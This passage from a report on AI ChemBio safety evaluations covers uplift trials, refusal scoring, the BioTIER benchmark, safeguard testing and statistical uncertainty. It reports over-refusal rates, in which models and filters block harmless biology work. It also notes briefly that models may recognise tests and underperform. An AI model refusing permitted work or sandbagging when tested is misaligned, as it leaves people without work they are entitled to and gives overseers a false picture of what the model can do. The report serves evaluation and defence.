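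Before the study, the researchers defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both in creating plans and in improving them. Neither the biology nor the chemistry results met this standard. Expert graders nonetheless rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans in biology and 69% in chemistry as expert-level instruction or better. A control group is necessary because good work by people with a model doesn't prove that the model improved it.

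Setting the rule in advance was good practice, but the rule is strict. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch, without improving existing ones, would not meet it. The test of improvement is also flawed because no group revised its plans without the model. The people who revised their plans had four more hours as well as the model, so any improvement might have come from the extra time.

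The table puts the studies side by side. For Amazon, it shows only biology.

| Study | Participants | Task | Control group's tools | Main result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 15 teams | Written attack plans | Internet | No significant difference (p = 0.64) | Not in Gupta and colleagues' summary |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers on biological threats | Internet | At most mild uplift, not significant | Not in Gupta and colleagues' summary |
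| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plans | Internet without the model | Uplift ratio 2.53 | Not in Gupta and colleagues' summary |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Biology questions and programming | Internet with AI search features off | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet with AI blocked | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
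| Gupta and colleagues (2026) | 139 novices | Written attack plans | Search engine and public websites | No material uplift | Not stated |

The "main result" column is not a sound basis for ranking models, because its three ratios use different formulas and the participants did different tasks. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues let participants use several of the same models in 2025, yet one study found a large uplift and the other found none on its main outcome. The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks, since a model can supply most of the answer to a written question but can't do physical lab work.

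No controlled trial of the strongest models of late 2026 appears to be public. The new biology tests that Turner describes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card all test the model by itself. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but this judgment does not measure how much more often such a person would succeed. Developers have less reason to run novice trials once they have decided to apply the safeguards, but the size of the uplift still affects how strong those safeguards need to be.

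### What to disclose

The table turns the advice on uplift studies in STREAM's Appendix B into a checklist and adds drop-out and registration, which are standard items in medical trials. The last column gives Hong and colleagues' answers to show how brief they can be.

| Item | What to state | Answer for the 2025 laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "novice" | Education, experience with biology and AI, and method of recruitment | At most two weeks of hands-on experience; 81% undergraduates; half from biological fields |
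| Motivation | Pay and bonuses | Hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the study |
| AI training | Who received it, how long it took and what it covered | Four hours for both groups, with no examples from the study tasks |
| Models and safeguards | Versions, filters and any additional tools | Leading models from three companies, with safety classifiers off; two new models added during the trial |
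| Leakage | Blocks, monitoring and known breaches | AI blocked on devices and network; four control participants reported some use |
| Drop-out | How many people left each group, and how the analysis treated them | 13 AI users and 12 controls left or missed too many sessions; all stayed in the main analysis |
| Statistical power | The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect | Planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, with a 90% chance of detecting it |
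| Advance registration | What the researchers registered, when, and what they changed | Main outcome before the start; analysis plan later, but before anyone analyzing the data knew the groups |

**Participants.** "Novice" covers a wide range of people. Hong and colleagues limited participants' hands-on experience but accepted biology students. Gupta and colleagues required participants in Amazon's biology group to have taken at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone with a completed biology degree. Some of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better than most people at getting answers from one. Companies sometimes use their own employees, who are easy to recruit but probably more technically skilled than many attackers. Employees may also share tips with coworkers in the study's other group.

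Participants often use AI less well than researchers expect. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells that were growing poorly might have helped a model find the problem. Most practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues thought that participants should be trained, or already know the tools, when a study aims to find the most a model could do. Training only the AI group is risky because the lessons may also teach some biology, and researchers could then mistake the effect of that knowledge for help from the model.

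A report should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. A study measures what the model can contribute if they are off, and the help a user would get in practice if they are on. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. If a report finds low uplift but doesn't mention safeguards, readers cannot tell whether the model was unable to help or refused.

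Readers need the number of people at each stage, from recruitment to analysis, to see how many dropped out. Without it, they can't explain even small discrepancies. For example, the group sizes in Amazon's study add up to 531, but its reported total is 527.

**Power.** The 2025 trial was too small to settle whether AI produces a moderate uplift, because its designers overestimated the success rates. They expected almost a fifth of the control group to complete the central tasks, but fewer than 7% did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. They published this figure, so readers can see how limited the trial's power was. A larger pilot study might have revealed the problem before the trial began.

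**Changes to the plan.** Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see the changes. After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to very few successes. Both changes are reasonable, and the researchers made them before learning who had used AI. Without a registered plan, readers could not have detected an unreported change to the criterion made after the researchers saw the results.

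A shared format would make these details easier to find. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) lists reporting uplift "in a standardized format" as one of its five priorities. It argues that different methods, baselines and reporting formats make developers' biological evaluations hard to compare. Any such format should at least require the results for each group, the control group's tools, and an uncertainty interval for the difference between groups, so that readers could put the results on the same scale.

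They still could not compare a written plan with eight weeks in a laboratory. Developers would have to use some of the same tasks and control conditions to make that possible. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and the solutions they describe include standardized libraries of tasks and numbered versions of the testing setup. If two companies used the same laboratory task and the same version of the "internet only" control, a difference between their uplift figures would be much more likely to reflect their models. Each company would still need enough participants to measure the difference.

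## How should refusals and safeguards be reported?

Safeguards affect every kind of ChemBio test, not only uplift studies. On a benchmark, a highly capable model that refuses most questions may get the same low score as a weak model that answers them all. Only the capable model would become dangerous if its safeguards failed, so reports should distinguish a model's underlying capabilities from the help it gives users with safeguards in place.

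### Separate tests for capability and protection

A deployed model may decline a request because it was trained to, or separate software, called a filter or classifier, may block the request or the answer. Turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, whereas a helpful-only model has neither trained refusals nor filters.

SecureBio tested both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The launch candidate refused, even with OpenAI's filters off, while the helpful-only version outscored every model SecureBio had tested before. A report containing only the first result would have recorded the refusal as a failure and missed this capability. Attackers sometimes get past safeguards, so a developer needs to know what the model can do without them.

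However, the training that removes refusals can also lower a score, as it did on one of the Claude 4 virology tasks. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 also scored higher on two ChemBio tests with its safeguards than without them. It is safer to run both versions, publish both scores and base the conclusion on the higher one.

Some safeguards are built into the model and can't be turned off. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes a group called capability limitation, in which developers train the model so that it never acquires the dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data. A helpful-only version of such a model also lacks the knowledge, so its low score is partly a result of the safeguard. The report should mention this, since attackers may be able to recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove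 from a finished model.

For capability tests, STREAM requires the developer to list the active safeguards. The developer must also state whether testers tried to get around them, or disclose that it tested only a version with reduced safeguards. Full credit requires a brief account of how hard the testers tried, such as the hours they spent, or a reason for not trying. If refusals affected the results, the developer should disclose how much, such as by reporting the number of questions refused.

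A test of safeguards should use the system that customers get, with every layer running. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most usage happens there, and capability evaluations at the highest. The low setting is a fair choice for measuring typical conversations, but an attacker will use whichever setting works best, so reports should give refusal rates for biology at both the lowest and highest settings.

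### How refusals change a score

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 60% if the developer counts refusals as wrong answers and 75% if the developer excludes them.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Count them as correct | (60 + 20) ÷ 100 | 80% |

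The 60% describes the help a user would get from the model as tested. The 80% is a ceiling that the model would reach only by correctly answering every question it refused. The 75% estimate is right only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That is doubtful, because models tend to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

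Suppose a second developer's model refuses nothing and gets 70 of the 100 right. It scores 70% under every rule, which is higher than the first model's score if the first developer counts refusals as wrong and lower if the developer drops them. Readers can't compare the two scores without knowing which rule the first developer used.

The same reversal occurs in real results. On World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16% of them. Counting those refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused only 4.9%, so its score would fall by less than three points. GPT-5.4 is ahead if refusals are excluded and behind if they count as wrong.

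Excluding refused questions from a model's score makes the score unreliable when there are many refusals. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, but it had refused over 90% of the questions. On its charts, SecureBio fades the marker for any model that refused more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign above 90%. Developers could easily copy these markings.

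The best way to score refusals depends on the claim. A developer arguing that its model falls below a danger threshold should count refusals as correct, because that is the least favorable assumption for its argument. If the score is still below the threshold, refusals cannot explain the result. The gap between OpenAI's two virology scores for GPT-6 Astra (55.78% and 63.11%) implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, and excluding those questions would give a score of roughly 60%. Developers could spare readers this arithmetic by always publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and refused answers.

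Reports also need to define what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then supplied much of the answer. On one task it said this in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected scores for these tasks exclude any run that contains a refusal statement, even if the model went on to solve the problem. In its BioTIER benchmark, SecureBio instead counts a response as an answer if it contains what the user asked for, whatever warnings come with it. The second rule is better for judging safeguards, because a model can state a refusal and still give the user the answer.

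### What a refusal policy should disclose

A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless readers know what the developer wanted the model to refuse. The report should list which topics are blocked for everyone, which are open only to verified researchers, and which are open to all. It should also give the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Anthropic covered most of this in its August 2026 account of Fable 5. Everyday health questions, education and much clinical work are open to all users. Blocked topics include virology, toxicology and molecular design, and a verification program gives life scientists access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of requests it blocks even though they are very likely harmless, so readers know that some of the over-refusal is deliberate.

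The account reports a relative reduction of 85% in biology-related blocks but does not give the over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell how many blocks remain. The new filters would stop 12% of harmless biology questions if the old ones stopped 80%, but only 3% if the old ones stopped 20%.

A report should also explain what happens when a safeguard triggers. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets an answer. Someone who ran a benchmark through the ordinary service could record Opus 5's answers as Fable 5's. Testers should count these handovers separately from Fable 5's own answers and from refusals.

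Over-refusal can be severe in professional work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. When asked directly to do the work, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. For most combinations of model and software, filters caused more refusals than the models did. GPT-5.5's filters alone stopped 40% of the routine tasks. Reports should separate refusals by filters from refusals by the model because a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

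### BioTIER

SecureBio released BioTIER in July 2026 to measure both kinds of error, answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. The difficulty, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, is that the knowledge that helps people make vaccines could also help them produce dangerous viruses. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers.

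| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | Almost nobody; only specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Legitimate research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

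The benchmark produces two scores. BioTIER-refuse is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses, and BioTIER-permit is the share of Related Biology prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on BioTIER-refuse and zero on BioTIER-permit, so a developer can't do well on both by blocking all biology prompts.

SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each response contained what the prompt asked for, unless a filter had already blocked it. The table shows selected results from *BioTIER*, including those for four models that SecureBio retested on 2 July.

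| Developer | Model | Refuse score | Refuse score, 2 July | Permit score, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 76.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 76.1% | Not repeated | 95–98% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |
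| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | Not repeated | About 98% or more |
| Mistral | Three models | 9–10% | Not repeated | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not repeated | About 98% or more |

Anthropic's strongest models refused more dangerous requests than other models did, but also more harmless ones. The harmless requests they refused were mostly close to the boundary with dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, rather than ordinary biology questions. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict how it will perform, since Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, scored only 41.1% on the prompts that models should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's second result is encouraging because the model refused far more of the dangerous prompts while its score on the prompts it should answer hardly changed.

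The refuse score combines two tiers with different intended audiences, so reports should give the result for each tier. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63% (249 of 398). A much more dangerous model that refused 63% of each tier would get the same score. The 66% that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol could reflect behavior close to either.

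Averages also hide gaps between topics. One topic, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, accounted for over 40% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. A developer who saw only an overall score of 95% would probably have missed the problem.

BioTIER measures how willing models are to answer but doesn't check whether the answers are correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, but some of those answers may be wrong and so less useful to an attacker. Developers can also get access to the prompts and could train their models to do well on them, so SecureBio keeps some prompts back to detect this. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, though SecureBio states that funders had no role in the prompts or analysis.

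The same model can look very different on another benchmark. *RefusalBench* lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts. These models refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) of benign research prompts. On BioTIER, however, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the prompts it should have refused and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Differences in the prompts, the grading or the service that hosted the model might explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer could make Kimi K2.6 look very cautious or very permissive by choosing which benchmark to report.

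*RefusalBench* ranks models by their refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus their refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.92 on this measure and Kimi K2.6 at most 0.09. If there are equal numbers of dangerous and benign prompts, the score gives equal weight to answering a dangerous prompt and refusing a benign one. Few people would accept that weighting for the worst biological risks, so reports should always give both rates.

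### Why refusal rates go out of date

A developer can change its filters after publishing a model report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28-point rise coincided with a switch from model refusals to filter blocks, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter.

SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, which means it answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. Its refuse score stayed near 99%. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while its permit score rose slightly. Both changes came from filters. A reader relying on launch-day figures in mid-November would have thought Opus 5.5 was less useful to biologists, and Grok 4.7 better protected, than they actually were.

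Safeguard results therefore need a test date and the versions of both the model and the filters. Developers should also publish new figures after a major change. SecureBio uses the same prompts each time, so its readers can be fairly sure that a large change reflects the safeguards. If a developer changed its prompts along with its filters, readers couldn't separate the two effects.

### Whether the safeguards hold under pressure

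A refusal rate on ordinary prompts shows how a model responds to people who ask plainly. A determined attacker would try other approaches, and *BioTIER* does not test deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, long conversations or languages other than English. A model could therefore refuse 99% of the prompts and still help a persistent attacker.

Developers can report how robust their safeguards are without describing any method of attack. Readers need to know who tested the safeguards, how many hours they spent, what access they had and whether the safeguards held. Finding no successful attacks in ten hours is much weaker evidence than finding none in a thousand. If the safeguards failed, the report should state how much useful help testers obtained and whether the developer fixed the weakness and had it tested again.

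SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 is a good example of how to report the limits of this kind of testing. Three experts spent about 22 hours talking with the model and found its refusals relatively robust, although some changes in wording weakened them. SecureBio says it did not systematically test resistance to attack and is unsure whether a highly motivated user could bypass the safeguards. The filters were also off, so the exercise couldn't show how well the full system would have resisted attack.

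### Reporting each deployment separately

A shared way of reporting safeguards is the aim of GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.
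2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, not once per model.
4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model's biological uplift grows within a capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings.
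6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight if those researchers get a less restricted model.

The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in current thresholds. OpenAI's High level, for example, covers everything from a model that only just gives a novice meaningful help to one that almost reaches the Critical level, and the same safeguards are unlikely to suit both.

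The third would do the most to make reports comparable, because many models no longer have a single set of safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards, so a report can use one capability result for both but needs a separate refusal rate for each.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 have very different safeguards, although OpenAI treats both models as High. OpenAI built Rosalind, a life-sciences model, by training GPT-5.5 further on biology, and offers it only to approved organizations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), Rosalind matches or exceeds GPT-5.5 on all but one of the company's biological risk tests. OpenAI trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. No automated monitor blocks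 its answers in real time.

Vetting is the main safeguard instead. OpenAI checks that an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, sound governance and the ability to control who uses it. Approved organizations must limit access to people who need it, and OpenAI monitors for misuse and can withdraw access. This exchange is reasonable because researchers need answers that the public version may block. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an earlier route to a less restricted service, acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

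The card describes these measures clearly but gives no figures on how well they work, such as how many organizations applied, how many OpenAI turned down or how often Rosalind refuses the malicious requests it should still refuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which covers specialized biological software, suggests what else a developer could explain: the tool's risk level, the criteria for a legitimate user and how the developer checks that users meet them.

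A benchmark score for Rosalind would also have to be interpreted differently. If Rosalind behaved exactly as SecureBio recommends for verified scientists, it would score 63% on BioTIER-refuse. GPT-5.5, a public model, scored 67.2% in its first run, which is well short of what SecureBio recommends for the public even though it is close to the ideal score for Rosalind.

The record below applies GovAI's third recommendation to Larch 2, the invented model used earlier.

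| Field | Public service | Vetted research access |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with an account | 40 organizations, from 65 applications |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, account monitoring | Vetting, refusal training for weapons requests, account monitoring; no filters |
| Effect of a block | Refusal; no handover to another model | Refusal, with possible human review |
| Catastrophe Avoidance prompts refused | 97% | 96% |
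| Dual-use prompts refused | 90% | 8% |
| Related Biology prompts answered | 94% | 99% |
| Combined BioTIER-refuse score | 94% | 63% |
| Robustness | Outside team, 300 hours; one serious weakness, fixed and retested | Outside team, 80 hours; refusals held |
| Test date and version | 3 November 2026, filter version 4 | 3 November 2026, no filters |

The combined score makes the research version look poorly protected, while the separate scores for each tier show that it is working as intended. The table still includes no test of the vetting, because refusal benchmarks can't show whether an impostor could get approved or an employee could share a password. Access controls and monitoring after release are the most important safeguards for a deployment like Rosalind, but GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly leave them out.

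## How should uncertainty be stated, in the score and in the conclusion?

Refusal rates, benchmark scores and uplift ratios all come from a limited number of questions or people, so chance affects them all. Developers use these numbers to judge how dangerous a model is, and that judgment adds uncertainty that a margin of error can't capture. A report should state the uncertainty in both the score and the conclusion.

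### The margin of error

For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the basic measure is the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If a model gets 23 of 33 questions right, its score is 70% with a standard error of 8 points, so the interval extends about 16 points either side. A model that gets 210 of 300 right also scores 70%, but its interval extends only about 5 points either side. It takes nine times as many questions to make the interval a third as wide.

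*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the testers could have used. The confidence interval around the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. ChemBio question-writers choose topics they know rather than sampling at random, so the formula for the interval is only an approximation for their tests.

The formula also works badly when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can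 calculate. The Wilson interval is 90% to 100% for a model that gets all 33 questions right, and 53% to 83% for one that gets 23 right.

STREAM also requires a report to state the confidence level of each interval. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that, of the three reports from spring 2025, only Google DeepMind's gave VCT intervals labelled with a confidence level.

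### Why repeating the test is not enough

A score varies partly because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts, and partly because the testers could have written different questions. Repeating the test averages out only the variation in the answers. If five of the 33 questions happen to suit a model unusually well, they will raise its score on every run.

Miller considers a case where difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right. A third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions, and repeating the questions cannot remove it. The table applies this example to a 33-question test on which the model averages 50%.

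| Runs of the same 33 questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±17 points |
| 2 | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±11 points |
| Unlimited | ±10 points |

A developer that ran the test ten times and treated the 330 answers as answers to 330 separate questions would report ±5 points, about half the correct figure. Another mistake is to calculate the interval only from the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

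STREAM's sample answers seem to make this second mistake. They describe a model that averaged 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval extends 5.2 points either side of the average, which is two standard errors based on the ten runs alone (2 × 8.2 / √10). In their criterion, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs but not for the sources of variation that the interval covers. Anthropic is similarly unclear in its card for Mythos 5.1. It reports 95% bootstrap intervals for VCT, calculated by rescoring many random resamples of the data, but doesn't say whether it resampled questions, answers or both.

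Repeats are still worth running. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation in the answers was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions. The spread between runs is also the right measure of uncertainty if the developer cares only about those particular tasks, not a wider ability they represent.

### Related questions

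Suppose a test has 300 questions, five about each of 60 experiments. A model that misinterprets one experiment may get all five of its questions wrong, so the 300 answers contain less information than answers to 300 unrelated questions. Clustered standard errors correct for this by including the correlation between results on questions about the same experiment. If that correlation is 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. A margin of ±5 points becomes ±9, the same as for a test with 100 unrelated questions.

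The correction can be even larger on real tests. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals were unreliable with very little data, so a test built around a handful of experiments may need a Bayesian method.

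### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, comparing them question by question is better than comparing their totals. Suppose model A gets 210 of 300 questions right and model B gets 195, a gap of 5 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of ±7.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the models question by question may change the conclusion. Suppose both models got the same 180 questions right and the same 75 wrong, while A alone got 30 right and B alone got 15. The 255 questions on which they agreed were equally easy or hard for both, so the luck of drawing those questions cancels out when the scores are compared. The margin of error on the gap falls to ±4.3 points, which makes the gap statistically significant.

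This method requires results for each question, which companies seldom publish. Without them, an outsider comparing two companies' models by their total scores on a test the size of the VCT has to allow a margin of nearly 8 points if each model took it once. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 was about two points. Miller recommends publishing the difference between two models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. A developer or an outside tester such as SecureBio could publish these figures even for a secret test, because doing so would disclose nothing about the questions.

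Charts that compare many models also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Six equally good models make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models and argues that claims about rankings should account for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

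### Average and best scores

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. The mean describes typical behavior, while the maximum usually shows the most worrying output testers saw. A single dangerous answer might matter even if the average is low, and it may indicate what users will achieve regularly once they learn to prompt the model better.

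A model's maximum score depends heavily on the number of runs. If its runs average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of five will typically be about 59% and the best of 30 about 66%. Two maximum scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Human baselines have the same problem. On Anthropic's RNA design task, the top participant's score is in effect a best-of-57 score, and the company compares it with the mean of eight attempts by the model. That is a demanding standard, so falling short of it is weak evidence that the model is less capable than a leading specialist. Reporting where the model's mean and best attempt each rank among the 57 participants' scores would help.

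Charting every attempt removes the need to choose a single number. Anthropic plots individual attempts for this task, but its design charts leave out those that scored below the median human, so readers cannot see how badly those attempts failed.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and other errors can be larger. Suppose the answer key for a 300-question test is wrong on 30 questions. A model that knows 70% of the answers would score about 63%, because its correct answers to those 30 questions would be marked wrong. The interval would run from about 58% to 68%, which excludes the true figure of 70%. Adding more questions of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

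Grading errors can push a score in either direction. An autograder that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would give 41% to a model whose true score is 30%, and 83% to one whose true score is 90%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied the extra variation from the choice of AI judge and the wording of its instructions. In its examples, which were outside the ChemBio field, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. For refusal rates, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a method by Feng and colleagues that corrects for an imperfect AI judge when a developer wants to certify that failures are below some limit.

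Weak elicitation lowers scores, sometimes by more than the margin of error. STREAM asks developers to report results under major variations in the test, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that they tried none. In the sample table, extra scaffolding, higher limits and taking the best of five attempts together raise the score by 16.4 points, from 47.3% to 63.7%, while the original margin of error is about 5 points.

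Elicitation also creates doubt about Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1. Red-teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the final model. Those weaknesses are its main stated reason for placing the model below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic says the problem modestly reduces its confidence. That disclosure is useful, but repeating some of the exercises with a better version would have been more convincing.

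A model that recognizes it is being tested may also refuse more often or do worse than it could, and its score would then understate what an attacker could get from it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The same concern applies to ChemBio scores. Developers could report whether they searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, and whether the score changed when they made the test look more like ordinary work.

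Even a perfectly measured score may not reflect real-world ability. Anthropic warns that its automated tests, which target specific skills, may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. In that case, the risk could rise while the scores stayed the same.

| Source of doubt | Likely effect on the score | Do more questions help? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few questions | Either direction | Yes | Interval and number of questions |
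| Wrong answer keys | Usually too low | No | Share of questions that experts dispute |
| Grader error | Either direction | No | Error rates on a sample that experts marked |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | No | Scores with more tools, time and attempts |
| Model recognizes the test | Probably too low | No | Results of checks for this |
| Test is a poor proxy | None, but readers may misinterpret the score | No | Known gaps between the test and the threat |

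Several of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its interval suggests.

### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

A rule-out threshold works best on an easy test. If a model fails questions that a novice could answer, it almost certainly can't give expert help. A rule-in threshold needs a test realistic and difficult enough that passing it is strong evidence of the dangerous ability. Such tests are much harder to build.

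McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, STREAM, gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it and would require further tests. At a minimum, STREAM requires a report to state whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a capability. For full credit, the report must give the specific thresholds, justify them, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test. A developer can omit these details for a test that contributes little to its conclusion, as long as the report states that this is the case.

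A report should rule out an ability only if the top of the score's confidence interval is below the threshold, and rule it in only if the bottom is above. With a 60% threshold and Wilson intervals, ruling out the ability would require a score of at most 14 out of 33 (42%) or 163 out of 300 (54%). A small test can still rule out an ability, but only if the model scores well below the threshold.

On the 33-question weapons test in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, Claude Opus 4 got 17 against a threshold of 27 (just over 80%). That result is reassuring because the interval around the score reaches only about 68%, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the shortfall. A model that got 23 would also have been below the threshold, but its interval would have reached 83%, so chance could explain the shortfall.

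### "Cannot rule out"

When a model passes an easy test, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence of safety, but it has little evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added stronger protections because, it later explained, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

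The wording in 2026 is more varied:

| Model | Threshold | Developer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability | Anthropic considers it "limited", with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | CB-2 | Not crossed, but Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| GPT-5.6 models | High | OpenAI is "treating" them as High |
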